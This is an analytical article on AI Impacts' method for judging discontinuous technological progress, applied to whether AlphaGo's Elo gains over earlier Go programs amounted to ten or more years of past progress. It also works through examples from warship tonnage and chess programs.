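# AI Impacts and the question whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity in Go performance

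## How does AI Impacts decide that progress was discontinuous?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other. The game began in China more than 2,500 years ago. It has far too many possible continuations for a computer to search them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives the number of legal moves as about 250 per position, compared with 35 in chess. Until 2015, no program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap (free stones placed before play starts).

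AlphaGo Fan, a version of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, between 5 and 9 October 2015. In March 2016 a later version, AlphaGo Lee, won four out of five even games against Lee Sedol in Seoul. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) called Lee the best player of the past decade and said the victory came ten years earlier than many had predicted.

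A program can arrive ten years earlier than people predicted without being ten years ahead of the trend, because people can misjudge a trend even when progress is smooth. To find a break in the trend, one has to compare the new program with what earlier programs had achieved, and that comparison requires a unit of measurement.

The usual unit is the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. If one player stands d points above another, the stronger player's expected score (the share of games won, with a draw as half a win) is

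expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Every 400 points of rating lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. For a lead of 230 points, 10^(−230/400) is about 0.27, and 1/1.27 is about 0.79, so the stronger player should win 79% of the games. Silver and colleagues equate that gap with roughly one amateur rank, or dan, on the online Go server KGS. (Their paper states the 79% figure but prints the formula with the natural exponential instead of a power of ten, which would give 64%.) The zero of the scale is arbitrary, and a rating is valid only within the pool of players whose games produced it.

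AI Impacts is a research group that studies the likely effects of human-level artificial intelligence. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014, and it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Its researchers studied the history of ships, bridges and cotton gins because people disagree about whether AI will approach human-level ability gradually or make a sudden leap along the way. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) suggests that a large leap would make advanced AI more disruptive and dangerous, and would bring it sooner than people predict. In that case, researchers would do better to ask how to prepare for the leap, or how to get some warning of it, than to extrapolate current trends.

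Nobody can observe that event ahead of time, but one can count how often progress in other technologies has jumped, use that frequency as a base rate, and adjust it for whatever is peculiar to AI. The researchers also hoped to learn which kinds of progress are prone to jumps, for instance whether jumps are more common in conceptual work than in other work.

### From a suggestion to a number of years

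AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. They had to choose a metric for each one, and the choice matters because a jump in one metric need not appear in others. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, might have changed the amount a worker could gin in a day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth, the number of injuries, or the value of cotton itself. AI Impacts estimates a discontinuity of 10 to 25 years in pounds ginned per person per day, but tentatively doubts that there was a large one in cost.

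The group excluded metrics that would contain jumps for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, or weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household found the cheapest grocery store. Otherwise, its choice of metrics depended heavily on what data existed, and the researchers dropped many suggestions because they found no data for them.

They then recorded the best value known at each date, using the highest figure they were confident of. If a source put a value at 10 to 12 in 1909, they entered 10. If they knew only that an advance had come between 2010 and 2015, they dated it 2015. They used some points to establish the trend but could not count them as jumps, either because there were fewer than two earlier points or because earlier data was probably missing.

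Next comes the rate of past progress, which is the average yearly gain between the first and last points of a chosen stretch of the record. AI Impacts does not fit a line through all the points. With that rate in hand, the size of a discontinuity is

years gained = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

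AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) applies the same method to the largest warships of the British Royal Navy, measured by an old formula that estimates cargo capacity from a ship's length and width. The record rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 2,351 tons in 1795, or about 5.2 tons a year. In 1804 the Hibernia raised it to 2,530 tons. At the earlier rate, those extra 179 tons would have taken 34 years. They took nine, so the Hibernia counts as a discontinuity of 25 years.

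Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, AI Impacts records no discontinuity when a metric only catches up with its expected progress, even if it stands still for a century and then makes all of that progress at once.

The group calls a discontinuity moderate if it amounts to between 10 and 100 years of past progress, large if it amounts to 100 years or more, and substantial in either case. The invented 95-year case is therefore moderate, just below the threshold for large.

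The last step is to judge robustness. When a record is short, sparse or noisy, the trend is so uncertain that a new point far from the best-guess line is unsurprising. The data on book production, for example, has one point every fifty or hundred years, so a point can easily land a century ahead of the curve. A robust discontinuity is one that clearly departs from a well-formed trend. Grace (2020) says in *Discontinuous progress in history* that these judgements were her own, and she counted only 20 of the 88 substantial discontinuities as robust. She had corrected enough errors in the data to assume that more remained, but she would be surprised if better work added or removed more than three large, robust discontinuities.

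### Where judgement enters

Most of the discretion lies in estimating the past rate of progress, and the arithmetic after that is simple. AI Impacts expects a trend to be either linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year) unless it is very clearly something else. Its researchers treat a record that does not curve upward as linear and lean toward exponential in doubtful cases. They generally do not look for a better-fitting curve.

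For an exponential trend, the same calculation divides the logarithm of the ratio between the new value and the last one by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, then subtracts the years elapsed. The choice between an exponential and a straight line changes the result for the iron-hulled warship Warrior, which measured 6,039 tons in 1860, when the previous record, from the same year, was 4,236 tons. Record tonnage had grown by a little under half a percent a year since 1637, and at that pace a 43% increase takes 77 years, which is the figure AI Impacts reports. A straight line between the same two dates rises by about 12 tons a year and would make the Warrior a discontinuity of 148 years, which is large instead of moderate. AI Impacts did not publish the 148-year figure, which is calculated here from the same tonnages. For any rising metric, a line gives more years than an exponential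 through the same two points, so AI Impacts' preference for exponentials makes it less likely to find large discontinuities.

Elo ratings leave less choice about which kind of trend to fit. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the percentage growth but none of the expected results, so it is natural to fit a straight line.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on where the trend starts. Suppose that a metric was basically flat from 1900 to 1967 and then became steep. For a new point in 1992, the researchers might use only the rate since 1967, which would make the advance look much smaller than it would against the average rate since 1900. Splitting the data can also make advances look larger. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in land speed records when it treated them as one linear trend, but found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when it split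 them into several trends.

A related rule determines when a new trend replaces an old one. After a single jump, the researchers keep the old rate as their best guess. After two in a row, they accept that a faster period has begun and start a new trend at the third point. They therefore still measure the second of two quick jumps against the slow rate from before the first. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, was far taller than anything before it, and the next record, the pyramid at Meidum, also comes out as a large discontinuity. Grace did not count Meidum as robust, because after Djoser it was unclear what to expect. The rule needs care when records come close together, as they may have with AlphaGo, whose two matches were five months apart.

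### How a different curve removes the jumps in ship size

On the usual assumptions, a linear trend up to 1804 and an exponential one after it, the Royal Navy's record tonnages contain eleven discontinuities of between 10 and 77 years. The ships' displacement, which is their actual weight, contains six. But AI Impacts noticed that another curve fits the tonnage data well:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

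Here c and d are constants. Plotted over time, 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage falls roughly on a straight line sloping down toward zero. Tonnage therefore roughly follows a hyperbola, a curve that grows faster and faster until it reaches infinity at a definite date, here about 1869. Measured against this curve, neither tonnage nor displacement shows a discontinuity of more than ten years.

The choice of trend matters most for the SS Great Eastern, a giant passenger ship launched in 1858. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it used the navy's record instead. It reasoned that the overall trend could not have been much steeper than the naval one, because the largest ship in the world can never be smaller than the largest warship, and the RMS Persia, the world's largest ship in 1855, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships. The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead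 of the exponential trend by tonnage and 407 by displacement, but 11 and 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic trends.

A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 1869 predicts ships of any size by that year, so the Great Eastern, launched in 1858, could not have been more than 11 years early on it. Its small lead is therefore weak evidence that it was nearly on schedule. The prediction also failed, since by several measures nobody built a larger ship for around forty years. The hyperbola is more credible for the earlier period, when its end point was still far off. It reduces the lead of the Ville de Paris of 1795 from 31 years to 7, and the approaching infinity cannot explain the reduction, because the curve fitted to data up to 1795 reaches infinity some sixty years later. The simpler explanation for those ships is that naval tonnage was accelerating in a way that neither of the standard curves captures,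 which is roughly what AI Impacts suggests too.

This is also why the rule against searching for better curves is defensible. With enough freedom to choose the formula, one can find a curve that fits almost any jump after the fact. Allowing only two standard shapes prevents that, but it produces some false alarms when a trend follows a different shape.

The result can depend as much on the metric as on the curve. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere separately studied the Great Eastern using length instead of tonnage and found a discontinuity of about 40 years. The ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, but doubling a ship's length while keeping its proportions gives it eight times the volume.

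### Why the frequencies are only an upper bound

AI Impacts looked for examples of discontinuous progress by asking on Facebook and Quora and by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt turns. It also offered rewards for strong historical cases, ranging from $50 to $500 according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. When the group described its methods, it had about fifty suggestions that it had not yet reviewed or had not finished studying. Go is not among the cases it completed.

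A collection made this way will contain more discontinuities than technology at large, as AI Impacts acknowledges. It wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and in what circumstances they arise, and it had no well-defined population of trends to sample fairly. It therefore offers its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. If a third of the selected trends contain a certain kind of jump, the share among ordinary trends is probably lower, but the data cannot show how much lower.

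Two caveats apply. The group examined some trends over fairly short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. It was also not very good at guessing where jumps had occurred. Grace reports that suggested discontinuities, such as penicillin's effect on syphilis deaths, often turned out not to be discontinuous, while the researchers found many real ones where they had not particularly been looking.

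## What has AI Impacts published about Go?

None of AI Impacts' case studies measures how far AlphaGo departed from the earlier trend in computer Go, although the group once asked for that measurement. Its list of research projects for outsiders included finding technologies that had caused a jump and measuring the size of each jump. Sempere quotes this item in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. It describes recent Go AI as a "particularly important" case to check for "a discontinuity in Elo rating achievable, adjusted for hardware".

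The last three words matter because a Go program usually plays better on a faster machine, where it can examine more continuations before each move. If a new program also uses far more computing power than earlier ones, its rating will reflect both better methods and bigger machines. Comparing programs on similar computing power would separate the two effects. AI Impacts probably put Go ahead of the other suggestions because it wanted the project partly to find out whether AI technologies are especially prone to jumps.

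The later version of the list, AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018), was last updated in March 2021 and does not include the search for discontinuities among its eight projects. The group had finished most of that search by April 2020 and may have dropped the whole item then, including Go. One of the remaining projects is to work out how much of the yearly improvement in some narrow area of AI comes from hardware and how much from software. Doing this for Go would provide the adjustment that the old item called for.

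Only two of the 21 case studies AI Impacts completed are about AI. They cover chess and AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet photo-labelling contest. AI Impacts drew a trend from the previous two years of the contest and found that AlexNet's error rate was less than ten years ahead of it. The group has therefore published a result based on a short record in at least one case.

AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) also has no entry for Go, AlphaGo or AlphaZero, though several entries concern algorithms, such as the simplex method for linear programming and the fast Fourier transform. For 14 of its 23 entries, the group wrote only that it had not investigated. The entries cover fewer than half of the fifty or so unfinished suggestions, so somebody may have proposed Go without its getting an entry.

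Filan (2021), in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, asked Grace about the cases AI Impacts had not examined. As far as Grace could remember, some came in when the researchers already had too many to handle, and others lacked data. Timing may also have made Go less likely to be examined, because AI Impacts offered its rewards for suggestions in 2015, before DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016.

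Grace also guessed that very large, robust jumps would be about as common in the unexamined cases as in the finished ones, which had ten in 38 trends. She qualified the guess because a jump may be easier or harder to establish than its absence. The guess is a starting point for someone who knows nothing about computer Go, but even a modest amount of rating data should outweigh it.

### The claim about AlphaZero

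AI Impacts came closest to discussing AlphaGo in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published on 23 February 2018 and last updated on 26 May 2020. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. The group reviewed arguments for expecting a large jump around the time AGI arrives and found none convincing, though it called the question open.

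One argument concerns AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. AI Impacts had heard people claim that it was a discontinuity, at least in one system's ability to play a variety of games. If that were true, similar technologies might be unusually likely to produce discontinuities.

The group first replied by asking whether anyone had cared enough about that ability to work on it before, but it had not investigated the matter. An example that Grace gave Filan helps explain the question. If somebody wrote the first program for "shmess", a game much like chess, after decades of progress in chess programs, the best shmess program would go from nothing to very good in one step. Most of that skill would have accumulated gradually in chess, so the jump would mainly show that nobody had tried shmess before. AlphaZero's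 range of games could be a jump of this kind.

AI Impacts also replied that a single jump among many areas of recent AI progress would not raise the expected number of jumps very much, and would give no reason to expect the next one in any particular area.

AI Impacts did say, however, that it would consider discontinuities around AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity in a metric people had already been working on. Its view would shift by more than the change in the base rate alone would justify, because many people expect AI to progress in jumps. AI Impacts had found no good explicit argument for this expectation, but a confirmed case would suggest that these people were right, perhaps for reasons they had not managed to put into words.

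AlphaGo suits this test better than AlphaZero does. Programmers had been trying to make computers play Go well since the late 1960s, so playing strength in Go meets the condition about earlier effort. The remaining question is whether AlphaGo's gain equaled at least ten years of past progress.

The same review mentions Go once more, when discussing the argument that intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm that somebody could discover all at once. AI Impacts notes that some people find it conceivable that the mental moves needed for Go would suffice for a large class of intellectual work. The group thought the argument weak, since people have invented many simple things and few of them caused large jumps. The passage is about what skill at Go might imply for other tasks, not how quickly Go programs improved.

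### Thirty years from beginner to champion

AI Impacts published one set of figures specifically about Go. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) estimated that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play. Human ranks start at 30 kyu, count down to 1 kyu, and then climb through the amateur dan ranks to 9 dan professional.

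Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of a thesis on pattern recognition, and Grace did not know how well it played. By 1987 programs were already better than human beginners, but the evidence does not show when they passed that level. The first stage could therefore have taken between 0 and 19 years, and the second stage took at least 30 years.

Grace put the end of that second stage in 2017. In May of that year, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Grace noted that this did not prove AlphaGo was the stronger player overall. But in October, DeepMind revealed a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasoned that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one would win more than half.

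The 11% follows from the Elo formula. A player who scores 89% is about 363 points ahead, and one who scores 11% is about 363 points behind, so the two gaps cancel. This assumes that rating differences add up across opponents, which may not hold if the new version was especially good at beating its predecessor. Still, 11% is a low score to require of a program that had just won a match against the same player.

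The 30-year crossing time doesn't show whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity, because it depends only on when programs entered and left the human range. Suppose the distance from beginner to champion is 3,000 Elo points. If programs gain 100 points every year, they cross in 30 years without a discontinuity. If they gain 50 points a year for 29 years and the remaining 1,550 in the last year, they also take 30 years. But those 1,550 points would have taken 31 years at the old rate, so the last step is a discontinuity of 30 years. Programs that gain 1,000 points every year cross in three years, also without a discontinuity.

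Grace also discussed with Filan the common claim that AI systems become superhuman soon after reaching mediocre human ability. Grace had not checked every narrow skill systematically, but found that AI commonly took decades to cross the human range. Filan cited AI Impacts' figures of 38 years for English draughts, 30 for chess, 21 for the video game StarCraft and about three for labelling images. Grace called the last figure very vague, for lack of good measurements of human performance. Filan added that in Go, AI took roughly 15 years just to get from the level of a good amateur to that of the best human. Go is therefore a poor example of rapid progress through the human range, even if AlphaGo covered the last part of it in one jump.

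### What the chess study shows about measuring Go

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* is the best model for a Go study. It uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which runs thousands of games between chess programs on standard hardware at tournament time limits. AI Impacts took the top program's year-end rating for each year from 1984 to 2018 from Wikipedia's copy of the figures, which it had not verified. It assumed a linear trend and found no discontinuity of ten years or more.

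The largest irregularity AI Impacts remarked on was a four-year jump in 2008. This is too small to count as a discontinuity under its rules, but it stood out because progress was otherwise so regular. In its 2018 review of arguments about AGI, AI Impacts had used what looks like the same jump as an illustration, dating it to 2007 and putting it at a bit over five years. The two readings of the same list differ by about a year, which doesn't matter when both are far below the ten-year threshold but would matter for a Go result close to it.

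The jump also illustrates how to adjust for hardware. The SSDF had moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz computer with 2 GB. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook Rybka 2.3.1. Either change might have explained the whole jump. But two other rating lists also rose sharply at around that time without a hardware change, so the new program must have accounted for part of it. The average program on the SSDF list gained about 120 points, and the SSDF's jump exceeded those on the other lists by roughly the same amount. AI Impacts concluded that new hardware and better software had both contributed.

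That reasoning depended on several rating lists and many programs, some of them tested on both old and new machines. Such a comparison would not be possible with a single program that its developers ran only on their own computers.

The chess result is also limited to standard hardware, because the SSDF rates programs running on ordinary computers. It shows smooth progress in chess software that people could run at home, but leaves open whether Deep Blue, the IBM machine with special chess chips that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was far ahead of earlier machines. AlphaGo raises the same difficulty. A study restricted to ordinary computers could miss its jump in performance, while one that allowed any hardware might attribute gains from AlphaGo's hardware to its methods.

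A comparable study of Go would need ratings, on a single scale, for the best program in each of many years before October 2015. It would also need games that connect AlphaGo to those programs, and details of the computers they all ran on. Data from the years just before the jump matter most. Grace told Filan that researchers often struggle to show that a technology was really worse immediately before a supposed leap, because an earlier version almost as good may have gone unrecorded.

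The Go data is weakest for the early years. Grace reports that David Fotland, who wrote the successful program The Many Faces of Go, warned that figures from before programs played on the KGS server are poor. Programs seldom entered human tournaments in those years and so had no ratings, which is why some of the early values are only informed guesses.

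## How many years of earlier progress did AlphaGo's jump amount to?

DeepMind rated AlphaGo Fan about 1,215 Elo points above Crazy Stone, the strongest older program it tested. At the pace of the preceding decade, that lead amounted to roughly four to seven years of progress, which is too little to count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' rules. If the earlier trend is estimated to be slower, the lead amounts to about 12 years, which would be enough. AI Impacts did not publish these results, which come from putting DeepMind's ratings into AI Impacts' formula.

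### The ratings

| Program | Hardware | Best rank on KGS | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 1 CPU | 5 kyu | 431 |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 2 dan | 1,298 |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 6 dan | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 6 dan | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | – | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | – | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | – | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | – | 4,858 |
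| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | – | 5,185 |

GPUs are graphics processors, which are well suited to running neural networks, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for that purpose.

For the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues held a tournament in which each program had up to five seconds per move. They added AlphaGo's ten games against Fan Hui, of which it won eight (all five formal games and three of five informal ones). They then used software called BayesElo to find the ratings that best fit all the results, and anchored the scale to Fan's existing rating of 2,908.

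*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives the ratings for the three newest versions. It also rates AlphaGo Fan at 3,144, compared with 3,140 in the first paper. The researchers included the match against Lee Sedol because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". A program trained against itself may beat its earlier versions by wider margins than its strength against other opponents would justify.

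### How fast were programs improving before AlphaGo?

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, meaning that a program needed about one fewer handicap stone each year against the same opponent. One stone is roughly one amateur rank. AI Impacts repeats the estimate in *Trends in algorithmic progress* but does not update it for anything after 2013.

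Some of the evidence comes from the Ing Challenge, a 1990s contest in which the year's best program received a large handicap against strong teenagers. Programs improved by a little under one stone a year on average, but unevenly. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and stayed the same for three years at another point.

From 2006, programmers adopted a new method, Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays out many possible continuations to the end of the game and focuses on the moves that have been winning. Older programs had gained little from faster computers. *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* reports that with tree search, strength scaled with hardware for the first time. In *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, yoyoma (2010) reported that Zen19, a version of Zen that played on KGS, was the first program to hold the ranks of 1, 2 and 3 dan there. According to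 *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), Zen19 rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012, or about 1.3 ranks a year.

Progress may have slowed after that. According to a forum thread, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), programs had reached 6 dan by March 2012, and 6 dan is still the best rank DeepMind lists for Crazy Stone and Zen in 2015. The ranks are not strictly comparable, because programs playing at blitz speed ranked about a stone higher than slower ones. Ratings from CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other, might have shown whether progress slowed, but Yamashita's *CGOS max rating graph* (2020) notes that the server was down from 2012 to 2015, the years that matter most for the trend just before AlphaGo.

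The long-run pace also looks slower than a stone a year when measured from the late 1990s. Nick Wedd, who keeps a list of matches between programs and people, describes one from the end of 1997 in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Three young players of about 6 dan each gave the leading program, Handtalk, 11 stones. Handtalk won two of the three games, which puts it near 6 kyu. From there to 6 dan in 2015 is 11 ranks in 18 years, or about 0.6 a year.

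### From ranks to Elo points

Applying these rates to DeepMind's ratings requires knowing how many Elo points a rank is worth. Silver and colleagues equate one KGS rank with a nominal 230 points, but their own tournament suggests about 150, because GNU Go at 5 kyu and Crazy Stone at 6 dan are ten ranks and 1,498 points apart. This estimate is also rough, because DeepMind used each program's highest rank on KGS, and the version playing there could differ from the one in the tournament.

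Grace's rate of one stone a year equals 150 Elo a year if a rank is worth 150 points, or 230 if a rank is worth 230. At the lower conversion, Zen19's faster climb equals 200 Elo a year, and the slow trend since Handtalk equals 92.

GNU Go's rating can be used to estimate yearly progress without the conversion. GNU Go used the best search methods from before Monte Carlo tree search, so its rating can stand in for the level of 2006. Crazy Stone's lead of 1,498 points over GNU Go works out to 166 points a year over the nine years to 2015. Some programs of 2006 may have been stronger than GNU Go, which would make the true rate lower. To bring it down to 110 points a year, they would need to have been about 500 points stronger, or more than three ranks.

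The one published estimate in Elo, from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), is an average gain of 84 points a year from the 1970s onward, based on games between programs and people. This average is a poor guide to the earlier trend because it includes AlphaGo and its successors. Leaving them out would lower the rate, so AlphaGo's jump would amount to more years of earlier progress. The ratings also come from a different pool of games, so 84 points there need not equal 84 points in DeepMind's tournament.

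### The result at each rate

AlphaGo Fan's gain over Crazy Stone was 3,144 − 1,929 = 1,215 points. If the previous record was a year old, the calculation at 150 points a year is

1,215 / 150 − 1 = 7.1 years

The table repeats the calculation for the other rates and versions, always starting from Crazy Stone. It uses an interval of 1.4 years for AlphaGo Lee, which played five months after AlphaGo Fan.

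| Earlier trend | Elo per year | Single machine | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published average since the 1970s | 84 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 20.1 |
| Handtalk to Crazy Stone, 1997–2015 | 92 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 18.3 |
| One stone a year, at 150 points | 150 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| GNU Go to Crazy Stone, 2006–2015 | 166 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Zen19, 2009–2012 | 200 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| One stone a year, at 230 points | 230 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.5 |

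AlphaGo Fan counts as a discontinuity only if programs had been gaining less than about 110 points a year. The threshold is about 87 for the single-machine version and 159 for AlphaGo Lee.

Whether AlphaGo Fan's jump amounts to ten years of earlier progress therefore depends on whether it is compared with the long trend or the recent one. AI Impacts sometimes starts a trend where progress speeds up. This favours the recent trend, since Go progress plausibly sped up in 2006, for a known reason. By that trend, AlphaGo Fan's jump amounts to less than ten years of progress. AI Impacts' rules also allow a single trend through the whole record, which could put the jump at ten years or more.

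The one-year interval is also an assumption, since DeepMind describes its copy of Crazy Stone only as the 2015 version. If programs had not improved since March 2012, AlphaGo Fan arrived three and a half years after the last record, and its lead, at 150 points a year, shrinks from 7.1 years to 4.6. Part of the apparent jump would then be catching up with the earlier trend. Yamashita extrapolated that trend in 2011 and expected programs to surpass the best humans in about four years, a forecast that was off by only about a year.

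### How reliable is the 1,215-point gap?

Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. Such lopsided scores are a poor measure of the size of a gap. Taken at face value, this one implies a lead of about 1,080 Elo points, but one more loss would have cut that to about 960, and no losses would have made it infinite. AlphaGo won every game against Crazy Stone, and DeepMind's 95% confidence interval for that win rate runs from 97% to 100%. A 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so the direct games support a lead of at least that much and set no upper limit.

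To narrow the range, DeepMind used opponents of intermediate strength. These were weakened versions of AlphaGo and the older programs given four handicap stones. The handicap made the games closer, but single-machine AlphaGo still won 77% of them against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen.

The handicap games also measure AlphaGo's lead in stones, the unit of Grace's original trend. White kept the usual 7.5 points of compensation for moving second, so under DeepMind's rules four stones were worth only three free moves. This handicap raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, or about 200 per move. AlphaGo still won 77% of the games, which is worth another 210 points, so the single-machine version was about four stones stronger than Crazy Stone. (The published ratings imply nearly five, because AlphaGo's expected score under them was 89%.) AlphaGo Fan's larger cluster added about one more stone,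 for a total of five or six. The earlier trend was one stone a year and one year had passed, so AlphaGo was four or five years ahead of it.

Games against people suggest an even smaller jump. In March 2013, Crazy Stone beat the 9-dan professional Ishida Yoshio with a four-stone handicap, while Zen lost to him with the same handicap, according to *Densei matches*. Wedd counts that handicap as three and a half stones under ordinary rules. Three years later, AlphaGo Lee beat a 9-dan professional 4–1 without a handicap, a score worth a little over one stone. So the total gain is between four and five stones in three years, which is less than two years ahead of Grace's trend. DeepMind's ratings imply a larger gap of about nine stones between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Lee.

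The comparison rests on one game by Crazy Stone. Professionals also keep their rank for life, so Ishida may have been much weaker than Lee Sedol. Even so, a twofold disagreement is a reason to distrust any result that depends on the exact Elo figures.

Crazy Stone's author, Rémi Coulom, raised a more basic objection to such figures in a reply to Yamashita's *CGOS source on github* (2021). Coulom argued that the Elo model is wrong when different kinds of programs play each other. If the programs have different blind spots, their rating differences need not add up across opponents. When Coulom reconnected a nearly identical version of Crazy Stone to CGOS after three years, its rating was about 450 points lower. Coulom suspected that the older tree-search programs, which had linked the weak programs to the neural-network ones, had left the server. An error of that size in DeepMind's tournament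 would equal three years of progress at 150 points a year.

### Hardware and effort

An early objection to the excitement over AlphaGo was that DeepMind had used far more computing power and far more people than anyone before. AlphaGo Fan ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, while Crazy Stone had 32 CPUs. Comparing the two programs therefore means comparing a small team using a modest machine with a large company using a cluster.

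The cluster accounts for only a small part of AlphaGo's lead. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the cluster's contribution at around 200 points, and in DeepMind's ratings it is 250. On a single machine, AlphaGo was still 961 points above Crazy Stone.

That machine had eight GPUs, however, and Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo was much weaker with only one. In a separate test with two seconds per move, its rating with one GPU was 2,181, only 252 points above Crazy Stone. A second GPU raised the rating to 2,738, and six more added 152 points. AlphaGo therefore needed a second GPU, but not a cluster, for most of its lead.

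Yet Crazy Stone could not have used those GPUs, and DeepMind gave each rival program the best hardware it supported. AlphaGo needed the GPUs to run its two neural networks, a policy network that suggested promising moves and a value network that estimated who was winning. Its lead over Crazy Stone depended on these networks. When the researchers removed both and left only the tree search, on the same 48 CPUs, AlphaGo's rating fell to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's.

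A proper hardware adjustment has to change the trend as well as the jump. Grace found that each doubling of computing power added about 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns, and that hardware accounted for around half of all progress in Go. If software accounted for only half of the 150 points gained a year, the software trend is 75 points a year. Single-machine AlphaGo had 50% more CPUs than Crazy Stone, which was worth about 60 points. The remaining 900 points come to 11 years of software progress. This treats the GPUs as part of AlphaGo's method. With only one GPU, the same calculation gives about a year and a half, and with two it gives about nine years.

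Elo adjusted for hardware, the measurement AI Impacts once asked for, can make AlphaGo look more discontinuous or much less so, depending on how one accounts for a kind of chip that earlier programs could not exploit. Grace's estimate of one half is rough and based on noisy data, so the 11-year figure is too weak to overturn the unadjusted result.

The argument from effort is harder to quantify. About 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, whereas Grace found that most Go programs came from one or two people or a university group. DeepMind also trained the policy network on some 30 million positions from games on KGS. A bigger team and more data may well explain why progress sped up, but AI Impacts' formula does not account for the resources used to set a record, so the explanation does not reduce the calculated size of the jump. It is more useful for forecasting, since someone who knew about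 DeepMind's investment could have expected faster progress than the old trend implied.

### One jump or a faster trend?

AI Impacts measures each new record from the previous one, so it compares AlphaGo Lee with AlphaGo Fan rather than with Crazy Stone. AlphaGo Lee gained 595 points over AlphaGo Fan in five months. At a rate of 150 points a year, that put it 3.6 years ahead, which is too little to count as a discontinuity. If DeepMind had skipped the match against Fan Hui and first shown AlphaGo in Seoul, the same program would have been measured from Crazy Stone. At the same rate, it would have been 10.7 years ahead and would have counted as a discontinuity.

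The later versions make the problem larger. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero added 327 more by October. Neither step alone equals ten years of progress at the old rate, but the total gain from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Zero was 3,256 points in about three years, nearly 19 years ahead of a trend of 150 points a year. Self-play bias may inflate the last part of that gain, because the newest versions played mostly against other versions of AlphaGo. It probably doesn't account for all of it, since AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under match conditions while using 4 TPUs to AlphaGo Lee's 48.

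From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, ratings rose by about 1,000 points a year, about six or seven times the earlier pace. A lasting increase in the rate of progress describes this better than a single jump followed by a return to the old trend. The change extended beyond DeepMind. Programmers had begun trying deep neural networks in Go in late 2014, and in January 2016 an experimental version of Zen that reportedly used them briefly reached 7 dan on KGS. Players noted in *Zen19K 8d* that a later version reached 8 dan after gaining a value network.

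## How does AlphaGo compare with other jumps, and what does it show about AI?

The best-known jumps that AI Impacts measured were far bigger than AlphaGo's. Across 38 trends, the group found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

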